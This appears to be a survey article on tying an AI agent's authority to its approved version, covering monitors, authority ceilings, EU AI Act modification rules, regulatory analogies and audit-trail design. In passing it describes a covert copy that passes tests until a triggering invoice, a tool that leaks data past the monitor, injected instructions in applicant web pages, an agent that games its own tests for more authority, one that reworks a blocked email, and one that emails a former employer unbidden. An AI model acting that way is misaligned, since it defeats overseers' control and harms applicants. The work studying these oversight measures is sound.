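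An agent can also behave like the approved one without being it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an agent keeps to its declared values and commitments when its model changes. The paper states that a good result doesn't prove that two runs belong to the same security principal, meaning the same holder of permissions. An attacker's unapproved copy of the invoice agent might pass every behavioural test until it received a particular invoice.

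The tolerance also has to be measured from the approved baseline every time. If a company instead allows a drop of two percentage points from one release to the next, ten releases that each lose one point will all pass, and the agent will end up ten points worse.

### Fit with the terms of the approval

An approval has conditions attached, so the most direct test is whether those conditions still hold. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, formalise this idea mathematically. They use the term "authorisation continuity" for the question of when a grant of authorisation remains valid after a change to the agent or its task.

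Their most telling case involves no change to the agent. A user lets a coding agent edit a program and run its tests. The tests pass, and the agent moves on to deployment by pushing the new code to a shared branch, from which other people will receive it. The agent would pass the first three tests for change, because its model, harness and list of tools are bit-for-bit identical, its function is still to write software, and its behaviour is not unusual. Yet the push alters a remote system and may be hard to undo, while the user had thought only about local edits.

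In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user fixes three things when issuing a grant:

- the effect ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects that the agent may ever have under the grant, such as changing certain files or paying certain suppliers;
- the initial active authority, P_0, which is the part of B that the agent may use at the start;
- the transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

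A monitor, which is software outside the agent's control, checks every action with a protected effect before it happens. As the work goes on, the surrounding system can propose a new active authority, P_t^prop. A reduction always goes through. An increase, or a swap of one permission for another, needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies. In every case the monitor then applies one rule:

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

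The symbol ∩ means that the monitor keeps only what appears in both sets. Suppose the invoice agent's ceiling, B, covers reading invoices, paying known suppliers and emailing known suppliers, and the agent starts with permission for the first two. After 500 correct payments, the system proposes letting it also email known suppliers and pay new ones. If the evidence is good enough, the agent gets permission to send the emails. It doesn't get permission to pay new suppliers, because those payments are outside B, and only a new grant from the user can change B.

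The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If the company switches to another provider's model and the envelope doesn't list such switches, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent attempts nothing beyond its ceiling. The ceiling blocks only forbidden actions, so the envelope is needed to stop an agent the user never evaluated from taking permitted ones.

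### What the theorem proves

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can push its effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. They call this non-amplification. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. The effects that an action really has, Eff(S_t, a), are all among the effects that the monitor verified in the request, Req(a). Here S_t is the state of the agent and its task at that moment.
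3. All active authority, including any that the agent delegates to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The monitor admits an action only if its requested effects lie within the active authority. Therefore

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The actual effects lie within the requested ones by assumption 2, the requested ones within the active authority by the monitor's check, and the active authority within the ceiling by the rule above. Since nothing gets around the monitor, this holds for every protected effect.

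The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in meeting its assumptions. Zhang and Zhang describe how the second assumption can fail. A harness reloads its configuration during a session and gains a tool that can send data over the network, but the monitor is not notified. The agent then runs its tests, which it is permitted to do, but sends the output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run tests and admits it, so data leaves the company, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

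The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent works well. If the invoice agent starts paying duplicate bills from known suppliers, each below the limit, every payment is within the ceiling. This is the main counterexample to the fourth test, because it shows that an agent can satisfy all the written terms even if nobody would approve it today. Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful, for instance when an agent reads a secret under one grant and sends a message under another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on such accumulation as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

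A good record doesn't raise the guarantee either. Some companies widen an agent's authority as it proves itself, and Zhang and Zhang don't object as long as a fixed ceiling remains. But an agent that can run its own tests may be able to produce the results that earn it more authority. If so, the user should assume that it could reach the whole of B. A dangerous permission stays out of reach only if granting it requires something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an outside evaluation.

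### Six kinds of change

To apply the model, someone has to decide which changes the monitor should look for. Zhang and Zhang list six classes, which can overlap.

| Class | Examples | Why the grant may no longer fit | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, edited instructions, updated memory | The agent may choose its actions differently | Examine the agent again and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
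| Capability | New tool, credential or network access | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Recalculate its authority, then narrow it or request a new grant |
| Delegation | New sub-agent | An agent that nobody evaluated may inherit the authority | Give the sub-agent less authority and tie it to its subtask |
| Task or phase | From testing to deployment, or from drafting to sending | The next action may be harder to undo | Set separate authority for each phase |
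| Trust context | An email or web page becomes a saved rule | An outsider may be steering the agent | Track where the content came from and review high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Changes to the approval step, the sandbox or the log | The safeguards may be weaker or under the agent's control | Block the agent until someone with higher authority has approved the change |

The list helps explain why simpler rules fall short. A grant that lapses whenever any byte changes will catch everything, but also lapse over many harmless edits. A grant tied only to the list of tools misses most of the changes in the table, including the move from testing to deployment.

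*Governable Individuals* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that keep learning. It ties a robot's identity to a frozen commitment about its boundaries, which only a signed decision can widen. Under both proposals, the agent is expected to change, but its limits are meant to stay fixed.

Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often real agents outgrow their grants or how often the monitor would suspend one needlessly. They offer no general method for choosing the ceiling, and a very high one makes the theorem almost useless. If a provider changes a rented model without telling anyone, the monitor has no event to compare with the envelope. Several permitted changes can also combine into one that the user would have refused. For example, a new software library and an edited setting might each be harmless alone but together open a route to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional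 drift and regard it as the main open problem in their model.

### When test evidence stops applying

The terms of an approval usually rest on test results, which may no longer apply after the agent changes. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) builds a permission system around this problem, in which evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if current conditions match those under which it can support a conclusion.

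Suppose testers evaluated an agent with version 17 of its harness, and the agent has since modified itself into version 18. The test report is still a true account of version 17. If its conclusions depended on something that the update changed, it no longer supports any authority for version 18. Shajari describes three responses, which a company can combine:

- It can cut the agent back until new tests are done, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them.
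- It can keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. The invoice agent might go on matching bills to purchase orders while a person makes the payments.
- It can leave the permissions alone if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of change.

The evidence behind an approval can stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. When prices start to swing more widely than they did in the tests, the evidence no longer covers what the agent is doing, even though its model, strategy and tools are the same. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits or require a person to approve each order. The behavioural test can miss this problem too, because the agent may still respond to any given input just as it did at approval.

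An order may get permission and then wait in a queue while new evidence reduces the agent's limits. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every permission. If an order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the system rejects the order and the agent has to ask again.

Shajari adopts the idea of a fixed ceiling, crediting Zhang and Zhang, but handles changes below it differently. Zhang and Zhang ask whether a grant remains valid after a change, whereas Shajari recalculates the agent's authority from the evidence that still applies. That seems closer to how an approver would reason, but it takes more preparation because someone has to list the conditions on which each test's conclusions depend. The system won't react to a condition that nobody listed. Shajari has tried the method in one prototype, a trading system with a simulated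 broker. Tests of the prototype showed that the software followed its rules, but not whether those rules would prevent losses in a real market.

### What an auditor has to observe

To apply the component test, an auditor needs a hash of every part that can affect an action, including the memory. If the model is rented, the provider's identifier can stand in for the model's hash. The auditor must also know what the hash leaves out, since Qin and colleagues' robot would pass a check of its certificate after any amount of learning.

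For the functional test, the baseline must state the agent's purpose narrowly enough that the agent could fail the test. Ferrario's checklist includes the conditions of use, the people the system is meant for and the uses that are explicitly excluded. The auditor then compares this statement with records of the jobs the agent did. A purpose such as "assist the finance team" is too broad for the comparison to be useful.

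A behavioural comparison needs two sets of measurements, one from approval and one from now, made with the same tests and scoring rules. The auditor also needs the original thresholds, any weights used to combine the scores, and an estimate of how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Tallam's pilot had no such estimate, which is one reason its numbers are hard to interpret.

Checking an agent against the terms of its approval requires the most evidence. The auditor has to see the ceiling, the envelope and the scope of each test, as well as the actual effects of the agent's actions, which may differ from what it requested. The auditor also needs a record of every change since the grant began, because Zhang and Zhang's rule applies to all of them. If someone switched off the approval step on Monday and restored it on Tuesday, a snapshot taken on Wednesday would match the baseline,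 even though the grant should have lapsed on Monday. An empty list of changes shows that nothing changed only if the monitor would have recorded any change.

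## Which changes need a new approval under the law?

The invoice agent would probably never need an approval under the EU AI Act, so no change to it would need a new one. The Act's approval procedure applies only to high-risk systems, and paying bills isn't a high-risk use, unlike ranking job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but finance agents only if they do something like judge people's creditworthiness.

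Suppose a retailer buys an agent from a vendor to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. This example is adapted from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

The approval is called a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. A new approval for the retailer's agent therefore means that the vendor checks its own product again and signs a new declaration.

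### What the definition covers

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

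The requirements in the third condition cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The definition doesn't state how large the effect must be, or in which direction, so under a literal reading an update that makes the ranking fairer also "affects" compliance.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, is less strict. Its test is whether the kind of hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen. Manufacturers also don't have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't impact. Schnurr traces the AI Act's concept to this tradition, which is a fair reason to read "affected" less literally, but the Blue Guide isn't binding.

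The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the agent's conduct can't change it.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, together with the measures that keep the system compliant.

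The vendor can therefore choose how broad to make its first assessment. If the assessment covers only shop jobs and one model, almost any later change falls outside it. A broader assessment costs more at the start but allows for later updates. Schnurr points out that this choice also determines who along the supply chain has to pay for reassessment later.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the retailer becomes the provider of the agent it bought if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer then has to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

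The original vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment to the Act specified that this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also added fines for refusing. A vendor is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

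Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor's records may therefore list the retailer as using the approved version long after the retailer has replaced half of it.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement would be a sensible place to require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, although the article doesn't mention this.

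### When these rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amends the EU AI Act and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes against the old text.

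Article 25 is in Section 3, so the amendment postponed it. Article 43 is in Section 5 and has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply.

If the vendor puts its agent on the market before 2 December 2027, a further exemption keeps the high-risk rules from applying until the agent's design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

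Nobody has assessed such an agent before, so its first significant change leads to its first approval. There is also no list of planned changes to check updates against, and the vendor has a strong incentive to describe every update as minor.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. They had not appeared by June 2026, when Schnurr described them as forthcoming. A month earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mentioned separate guidelines on Article 25 that were still in preparation. Even final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

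### Five changes to a recruitment agent

**A prompt edit** may or may not need a new approval. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, this is very unlikely to affect compliance. But if the retailer tells the agent to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment, the agent may rank parents lower, a risk the vendor never assessed. That edit is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

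The answer is less clear if the retailer changes the scoring weights through a settings page supplied by the vendor. The vendor obviously foresaw that customers would use the page. Schnurr leaves this case open. The retailer's position seems much better if the vendor tested the whole range of settings and not just the default.

**A new tool** will usually require a new approval. According to Schnurr, adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously may affect compliance. If the agent gains web search and starts looking up applicants, it will read pages that the applicants wrote, and one of them may contain hidden instructions to rank its author first. A test in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a related EU law on the security of digital products, fits this case well. The test is whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes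 known risks more likely or more severe. The vendor can avoid a new assessment only if it included web search in the original assessment and switched it on later.

Whether **a replaced model** needs a new approval depends mostly on the plan. In one of Schnurr's variants, the vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer one and prediction accuracy changes significantly. If the first assessment anticipated such swaps and set limits for them, the vendor may be able to go ahead without a new approval. A plan that only reserves the right to use "future models" shouldn't be enough, because it gives no reason to think that the next model will comply.

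The model's supplier may also change it without telling the vendor. The definition doesn't depend on who made a change or who knew about it, so the recruitment agent may have undergone a substantial modification that its provider can't see. Article 25 applies to any "third party" that makes a substantial modification, so on a literal reading, the model's supplier could become the provider of a recruitment system it doesn't know exists. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and it would help if the guidelines ruled it out.

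If the vendor releases the new version gradually, starting with a trial for a tenth of its customers, the trial might count as product testing, which the Act partly exempts, or as deployment of a modified system. Schnurr finds the boundary unclear.

**Accumulated memory** fits the exception in Article 43(4) fairly well. Nannini and colleagues read the Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" to include accumulated memory, so it is natural to treat an agent that accumulates memory as one that continues to learn. The vendor would have to describe in advance what the agent may store and how far the stored memory may shift its rankings. Shifts within those limits would need no new assessment.

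It is hard to tell when the limit was crossed. A single note in the agent's memory may not matter much, but 5,000 of them might. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would burden providers. The same review could cover memory. Each review would have to compare the agent with the original assessment, not with the previous review.

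**Unexpected tool use with no edit** is the hardest of the five. Suppose the agent has an email tool for arranging interviews. One day, although nobody has edited anything, it emails an applicant's former employer, gets a poor reference and moves the applicant down the list.

When an agent does something the tests didn't reveal, it is doubtful that this is "a change to an AI system", because the system may be exactly the one the vendor assessed. Its intended purpose hasn't changed either, because the vendor's documents are the same. On this reading, the agent needs no new approval, though the first one may not have been justified. The vendor would have to investigate and correct the fault under its other duties.

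Nannini and colleagues ask where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins when a system drifts during operation, which implies that some drift could count as substantial modification. This makes sense if stored memories led the agent to write the email, because something in the system had then changed. An auditor would need to know what was in the agent's memory when it sent the email to decide whether that change was expected adaptation or substantial modification.

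### When a general-purpose agent strays into a high-risk use

The retailer might instead give all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department uses it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, and eventually follows its suggestions about whom to interview. Or someone tells the assistant to "sort out next month's staffing", and it starts ranking applicants without being asked to.

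Schnurr argues that Article 25 fits these cases poorly. It makes someone a provider when they modify a system's purpose, but here nobody decided to change it. A substantial modification also has to be judged against an initial conformity assessment, which the assistant never had and general-purpose systems typically lack.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose depends on how the provider describes it. If the provider presents the system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will be deemed to include them. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a manager using the system to choose between candidates. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

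If this stays in the final text, the provider of a general-purpose agent will have to either restrict it credibly or assess it for high-risk uses. An assessment would create the missing baseline. But it would have to cover recruitment, credit, education and more, and a document that broad may not help much in deciding whether a particular change matters.

### Does untraceable drift keep an agent off the market?

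Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. If they are right, a provider could not lawfully put such an agent on the EU market.

The word "currently" is wrong as of December 2026. The paper dates from April, three months before the amendment, and describes the requirements as already binding on systems placed on the market "after the applicable dates". But the earliest of those dates was August 2026 at the time, and is now December 2027. Until then, the high-risk requirements don't stop anyone from selling a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect only in 2028.

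The exemption for older systems weakens the conclusion further. An agent that reaches the market in November 2027 can stay there until its design changes significantly. Drift from memory or new surroundings probably isn't a design change, and nobody can show that it is if the drift can't be traced. The exemption may therefore protect the agents that worry Nannini and colleagues most.

There is a good argument for the conclusion where agents do come under the requirements. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its logs must help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. If an agent's behaviour can move outside the assessed limits without leaving a trace, its logs don't meet that requirement. The provider also can't honestly declare that the system still complies, because it has no way to know.

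The strength of this argument depends on what "untraceable" means. If it means that nobody can detect the drift by any method, the conclusion follows almost immediately, but few agents are that opaque, since a vendor can run the same 500 test applications every week and compare the rankings. If it means only that nobody can explain the drift, the conclusion is too strong. The Act requires records of relevant events and adequate performance, and a provider might supply both without knowing why the model's behaviour changed. The agents most clearly at risk are those whose vendors keep no record of memory or model versions and don't repeat their tests.

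The technical standards that should settle such details were unfinished when Nannini and colleagues wrote, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Regulators of medical devices, cars and medicines have dealt with the same problem for longer, and each group ties a version to an approval differently.

### Medical devices: approve the change in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

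Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan for changing the software has three parts. The first lists specific modifications, such as retraining the model to read images from a second brand of scanner. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each modification, and how the update will reach hospitals. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together.

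The company can release the retrained model without asking the FDA again if it passes; otherwise, the company has to keep the old version or make a new submission. It can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use, and changing the plan generally requires the FDA's agreement. The evidence is the authorised plan and the company's own quality records, which show the tests and results for each version. FDA inspectors can examine these records.

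Makers of many devices get clearance by showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing product has changed under a plan, the law lets them compare the new one only with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved.

### Cars: a number for the approved software

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in vehicles. It entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car, an authority must approve the type under separate regulations for steering, braking and other systems. Regulation 156 links each of those approvals to the software it covers through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the regulation. The steering regulation is number 79, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN.

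An inspector can read the number from the car through a standard interface such as the diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register that lists all the relevant software for every number, before and after each update. The register includes the software versions and the data needed to check that the files are intact. A manufacturer may declare the software versions and the approvals they belong to instead of storing the numbers in the car.

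Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects an approved system or adds a function that the car didn't have at approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority. The number changes when the authority extends the approval or grants a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can send the update without asking the authority, and the number stays the same.

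Unlike a hash, an RXSWIN can stay the same when the software changes. Two cars with the same R79SWIN may run slightly different steering software if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. This avoids a hash's false alarms but relies on the manufacturer's judgement, so authorities also audit the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

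### Medicines: freeze the model

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a new annex on artificial intelligence to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines, and took comments until October. The draft is the strictest of the three designs. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used for these purposes.

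Suppose a factory uses a model to reject cracked vials on a production line. Before testing, the factory has to describe the intended use in detail and set pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It then tests the model on data the developers didn't use to train it, and puts the tested model under configuration control.

The factory can't change the model without a new evaluation. If it changes something around the model, such as the camera or the kind of glass, the draft says it must consider whether it has to repeat the tests, and fully justify any decision not to. It must also monitor whether the vials on the line still resemble those in the test data. The factory makes these decisions without asking a regulator each time, and inspectors can later read the test reports, change records and justifications.

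### What could carry over to agents

The FDA's plan is the best model for deliberate changes. The vendor of the recruitment agent could list model swaps, prompt edits and two or three new tools, with tests and pass marks for each. The AI Act already leaves room for this through the words "foreseen or planned". But under the Act the vendor would usually approve its own plan, whereas the FDA reads and authorises a medical plan before anyone relies on it.

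Such a plan also requires the software to have a purpose narrow enough that testers can set a pass mark. They can measure how often software misses a stroke, but they have no comparable measure for an assistant that may do anything in an office. A workable plan for a general-purpose agent would have to cover a few named tasks, such as paying invoices or arranging interviews, and the agent would not be approved to take consequential actions outside those tasks.

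The vehicle identifier would be easy to copy for agents. Each action record could carry the number of the approval that covers it, with one number for payments and another for email, and a register could list the components behind each number. A change to the email tool would then not affect the payment approval, provided the two functions are separate. Functions are mostly separate in a car, but an agent uses one model and one memory for all of them, so replacing the model would call every approval into question.

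A carmaker can also check every file in its register, but an agent's vendor can't do this for a model it rents. The model's supplier would have to sign an entry in the vendor's register and have a duty to report changes. Article 25(4) could support that duty if the parties write it into their contract.

A strict reading of Annex 22 excludes language-model agents from critical uses, and for some uses that may be right. Two of its practices would still suit these agents: recording the reasons for every decision not to retest, and checking that current inputs still resemble the tested ones. The freeze would suit the ordinary software around the agent.

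None of the three designs deals well with several changing systems that depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthetics and watch for complications afterwards. The provider of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance. The update is permitted, but the same score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems may be working outside the range in which their providers tested them. Each system still has a valid approval, but nobody has approved the combination. An agent that calls other companies' agents would have the same problem whenever one of them changed.

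## What must the audit trail record?

An auditor can apply a rule about changes only to recorded changes. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that pays refunds. The shop may record approvals, software releases and payments, but in unconnected systems.

An audit trail that connects an agent's actions to the approved version has three layers. The approval layer records what somebody approved, the change layer records every change to the agent's configuration since then, and the action layer records what the agent did. Different departments can keep the layers in different systems, provided that each action record identifies the configuration the agent was using and each configuration can be traced, change by change, to an approval.

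### The fields in each layer

The table lists the main fields, each with a question that an auditor can't answer if the field is missing.

| Layer | Field | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Baseline | What should the running agent match? |
| Approval | Approver and date | Did someone with the authority approve the agent before it acted? |
| Approval | Conditions | Did the approval cover this purpose, this amount and this kind of change? |
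| Approval | Expiry | Was the approval still valid? |
| Change | Configuration before and after | How did the approved agent become the one now running? |
| Change | Assessment | Did anyone check whether the earlier tests still applied? |
| Change | Sign-off and its date | Did the change have permission when it took effect? |
| Action | Request | Who or what set the agent to work? |
| Action | Configuration in force | Which version acted? |
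| Action | Tool call with its arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Action | Grant | Did the agent have permission for this act? |
| Action | Result | Did the attempt succeed? |
| Action | Human intervention | Did a person approve, alter or stop it? |

An approval can expire when something changes as well as on a set date. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record of the terms that one agent accepts when it uses another company's agent. The record can lapse on a set day, when the other company publishes new terms, when capabilities change, or after any change at all. An approval for the refund agent could likewise lapse as soon as someone replaces the model.

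The approver's name is weak evidence that they understood what they were approving. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms of service each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records showed that users had accepted the terms, but not whether they had understood them. A busy manager can approve an agent just as fast, so the approval entry should at least identify the test reports the manager received.

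The trail must record both the arguments and the result of each tool call, because what the agent requested may not match what happened. The arguments are the details that the agent fills in, such as the order number and the amount. If the payment service times out and the harness tries again, the two calls may have produced one refund or two. The trail also needs an entry for each attempt that a control blocked. Kadaboina points out that a refusal with no entry looks the same as a silent failure.

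Kadaboina would add a field for the agent's reasoning, where the agent cites the clause it considered, gives its decision and explains it in a sentence or two. He calls this "proof of adherence", which is too strong because the model generates the explanation, and it may not reflect the real cause of the action. Kadaboina acknowledges self-attestation as one of the model's limitations. The explanation can still help an investigator get started, but the tool call and the grant are much better evidence.

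### Events from selection to retirement

Much of the change layer can come from software that companies already use. Ojewale and colleagues set out what to record at each stage of a language model's life:

- **Pretraining.** The developer records where the training data came from, how it filtered them and which training run produced the released model.
- **Selection.** The organisation that picks the model records the exact release, the licence restrictions, the uses it has in mind and who will own the project.
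- **Adaptation and evaluation.** It records any further training and every version of the prompts, tools and safety policies. It also records the test results, what the tests covered and the decision to release.
- **Deployment.** It records which version went live, where, for which users and with which settings, and who may change it or roll it back.
- **Operation.** It records recurring checks, signs of drift, incidents and what staff did about them.

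The shop can't fill in the pretraining stage for a model it rents. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. The provider keeps its log private but publishes a signed reference to an entry, along with a few non-sensitive fields such as a version identifier and a hash. The shop's auditor can then check the connection without seeing the training data. The design is sensible, but it depends on providers agreeing to publish the pointers.

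Software can record technical events automatically, such as a ServingConfigChanged event when someone edits a prompt template or a DeploymentCompleted event when a new version goes live. People have to write the governance events, which come in three types. An Approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or scope. An Attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, for instance that testing is complete. Each governance entry has to give the owner, reasons, scope and constraints, and cite its supporting documents.

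Every event has a small set of core fields, including the time, the actor, the event type, and identifiers for the model and the deployment. An industry or company can add stricter rules in what the framework calls a profile. For example, a profile might require an Approval event before any DeploymentCompleted event, and a program could check that rule at each release.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source version in Python. Developers can connect it to common training software by adding a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval from a command line without changing the application's code. The software shows that collecting these events is feasible, though it implements only part of the design.

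The framework is for language models in general, and its examples of daily events are requests to the model, its responses, guardrail alerts and incidents. An organisation that runs an agent therefore has to add its own records of the agent's actions. For a single refund, a refund agent might send five requests to the model and make two tool calls, and the auditor most needs the record of the tool call that moves the money.

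### What an auditor needs for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should produce and work back to the evidence. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection that the record has against alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on one of five dimensions of auditability.

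**Action recoverability** is whether the auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. Nian and colleagues measure it by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields that the log keeps for each action. If an action record needs six fields and the log holds only the time of each refund, the log scores 100% on the first measure and about 17% on the second.

**Lifecycle coverage** is whether the auditor can reconstruct the circumstances of an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that, between them, a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor can't distinguish a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

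A gap in the audit trail can mean that a phase never happened or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase. Similarly, the human-intervention field in an action record should contain "none required" when no person had to act, because a blank could also mean that the approval step failed.

**Policy checkability** means the log contains enough to decide whether the agent followed a rule. **Responsibility attribution** means the auditor can follow the chain from the user through the agent to the tool and the service behind it. If one agent delegates a job to another and the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can see who acted but not who started the job. **Evidence integrity** means no one could have altered the entries unnoticed, and the other four properties are of little use without it.

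None of the five is specifically about versions. Nian and colleagues define auditability relative to a set of policies, so a company with no policy on versions could meet their definition without knowing which version paid a refund. The company first has to write a rule such as "only an approved configuration may pay refunds". The log must then include the configuration as a field.

### Why one missing field can defeat the audit

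Nian and colleagues' proof that a missing field can make compliance undecidable concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check. Against a given log, L, a policy, π, has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means that the log can't settle the question. Let F be the set of fields that the policy requires, and S the set of recorded steps that could help to decide it. If S isn't empty and some field in F is missing from every step in S, then

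π(L) = ⊥

If the log doesn't record the agent's configuration, a refund paid by an approved configuration and one paid by an unapproved configuration can leave identical entries. Any procedure that reads only the log must then classify both as approved or both as unapproved, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The audit trail doesn't need to repeat every field in each action record, because there is a gap only if a field is missing from every relevant step. The approver's name, for example, can appear once, in the approval layer, as long as the action record links to that layer. The link then becomes a required field, because losing it has the same effect as losing the name.

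The result needs some care when a rule combines several conditions. Suppose a policy allows refunds only if they are at most €200 and come from an approved configuration. A €250 refund breaks the policy whichever configuration issued it, so a log that omits configurations can still prove some violations. But it can never prove compliance, which is what the shop will usually want to show. Splitting the policy into two rules makes it clear which one can be checked from the log.

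The company should write out its policies before it designs the log, list the fields that each policy needs, and check that the log includes them all. This takes an afternoon for a refund agent with a dozen rules. If the company adds a missing field in July, the entries from June will still lack it.

### How a configuration fingerprint works

Copying the agent's full instructions and tool definitions into every action record would waste a lot of space. A configuration fingerprint avoids this by reducing the whole configuration to one hash. A program can calculate it in four steps:

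1. It lists the components, which are at least the model's dated identifier, the text of the instructions and the definition of each tool. The list should also include settings such as temperature, the permission rules and the harness release.
2. It writes the list in a canonical form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of fields. Otherwise a stray space would change the hash.
3. It applies a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
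4. It stores the full list in the change layer and puts only the fingerprint in each action record.

In short:

fingerprint = SHA-256(canonical(model, instructions, tools, settings))

Kadaboina uses the same method to identify versions of a policy document, with one extra step. The document includes a field for its own hash, so the program leaves that field empty while calculating the hash and fills it in afterwards. Anyone who checks the hash has to empty the field again first.

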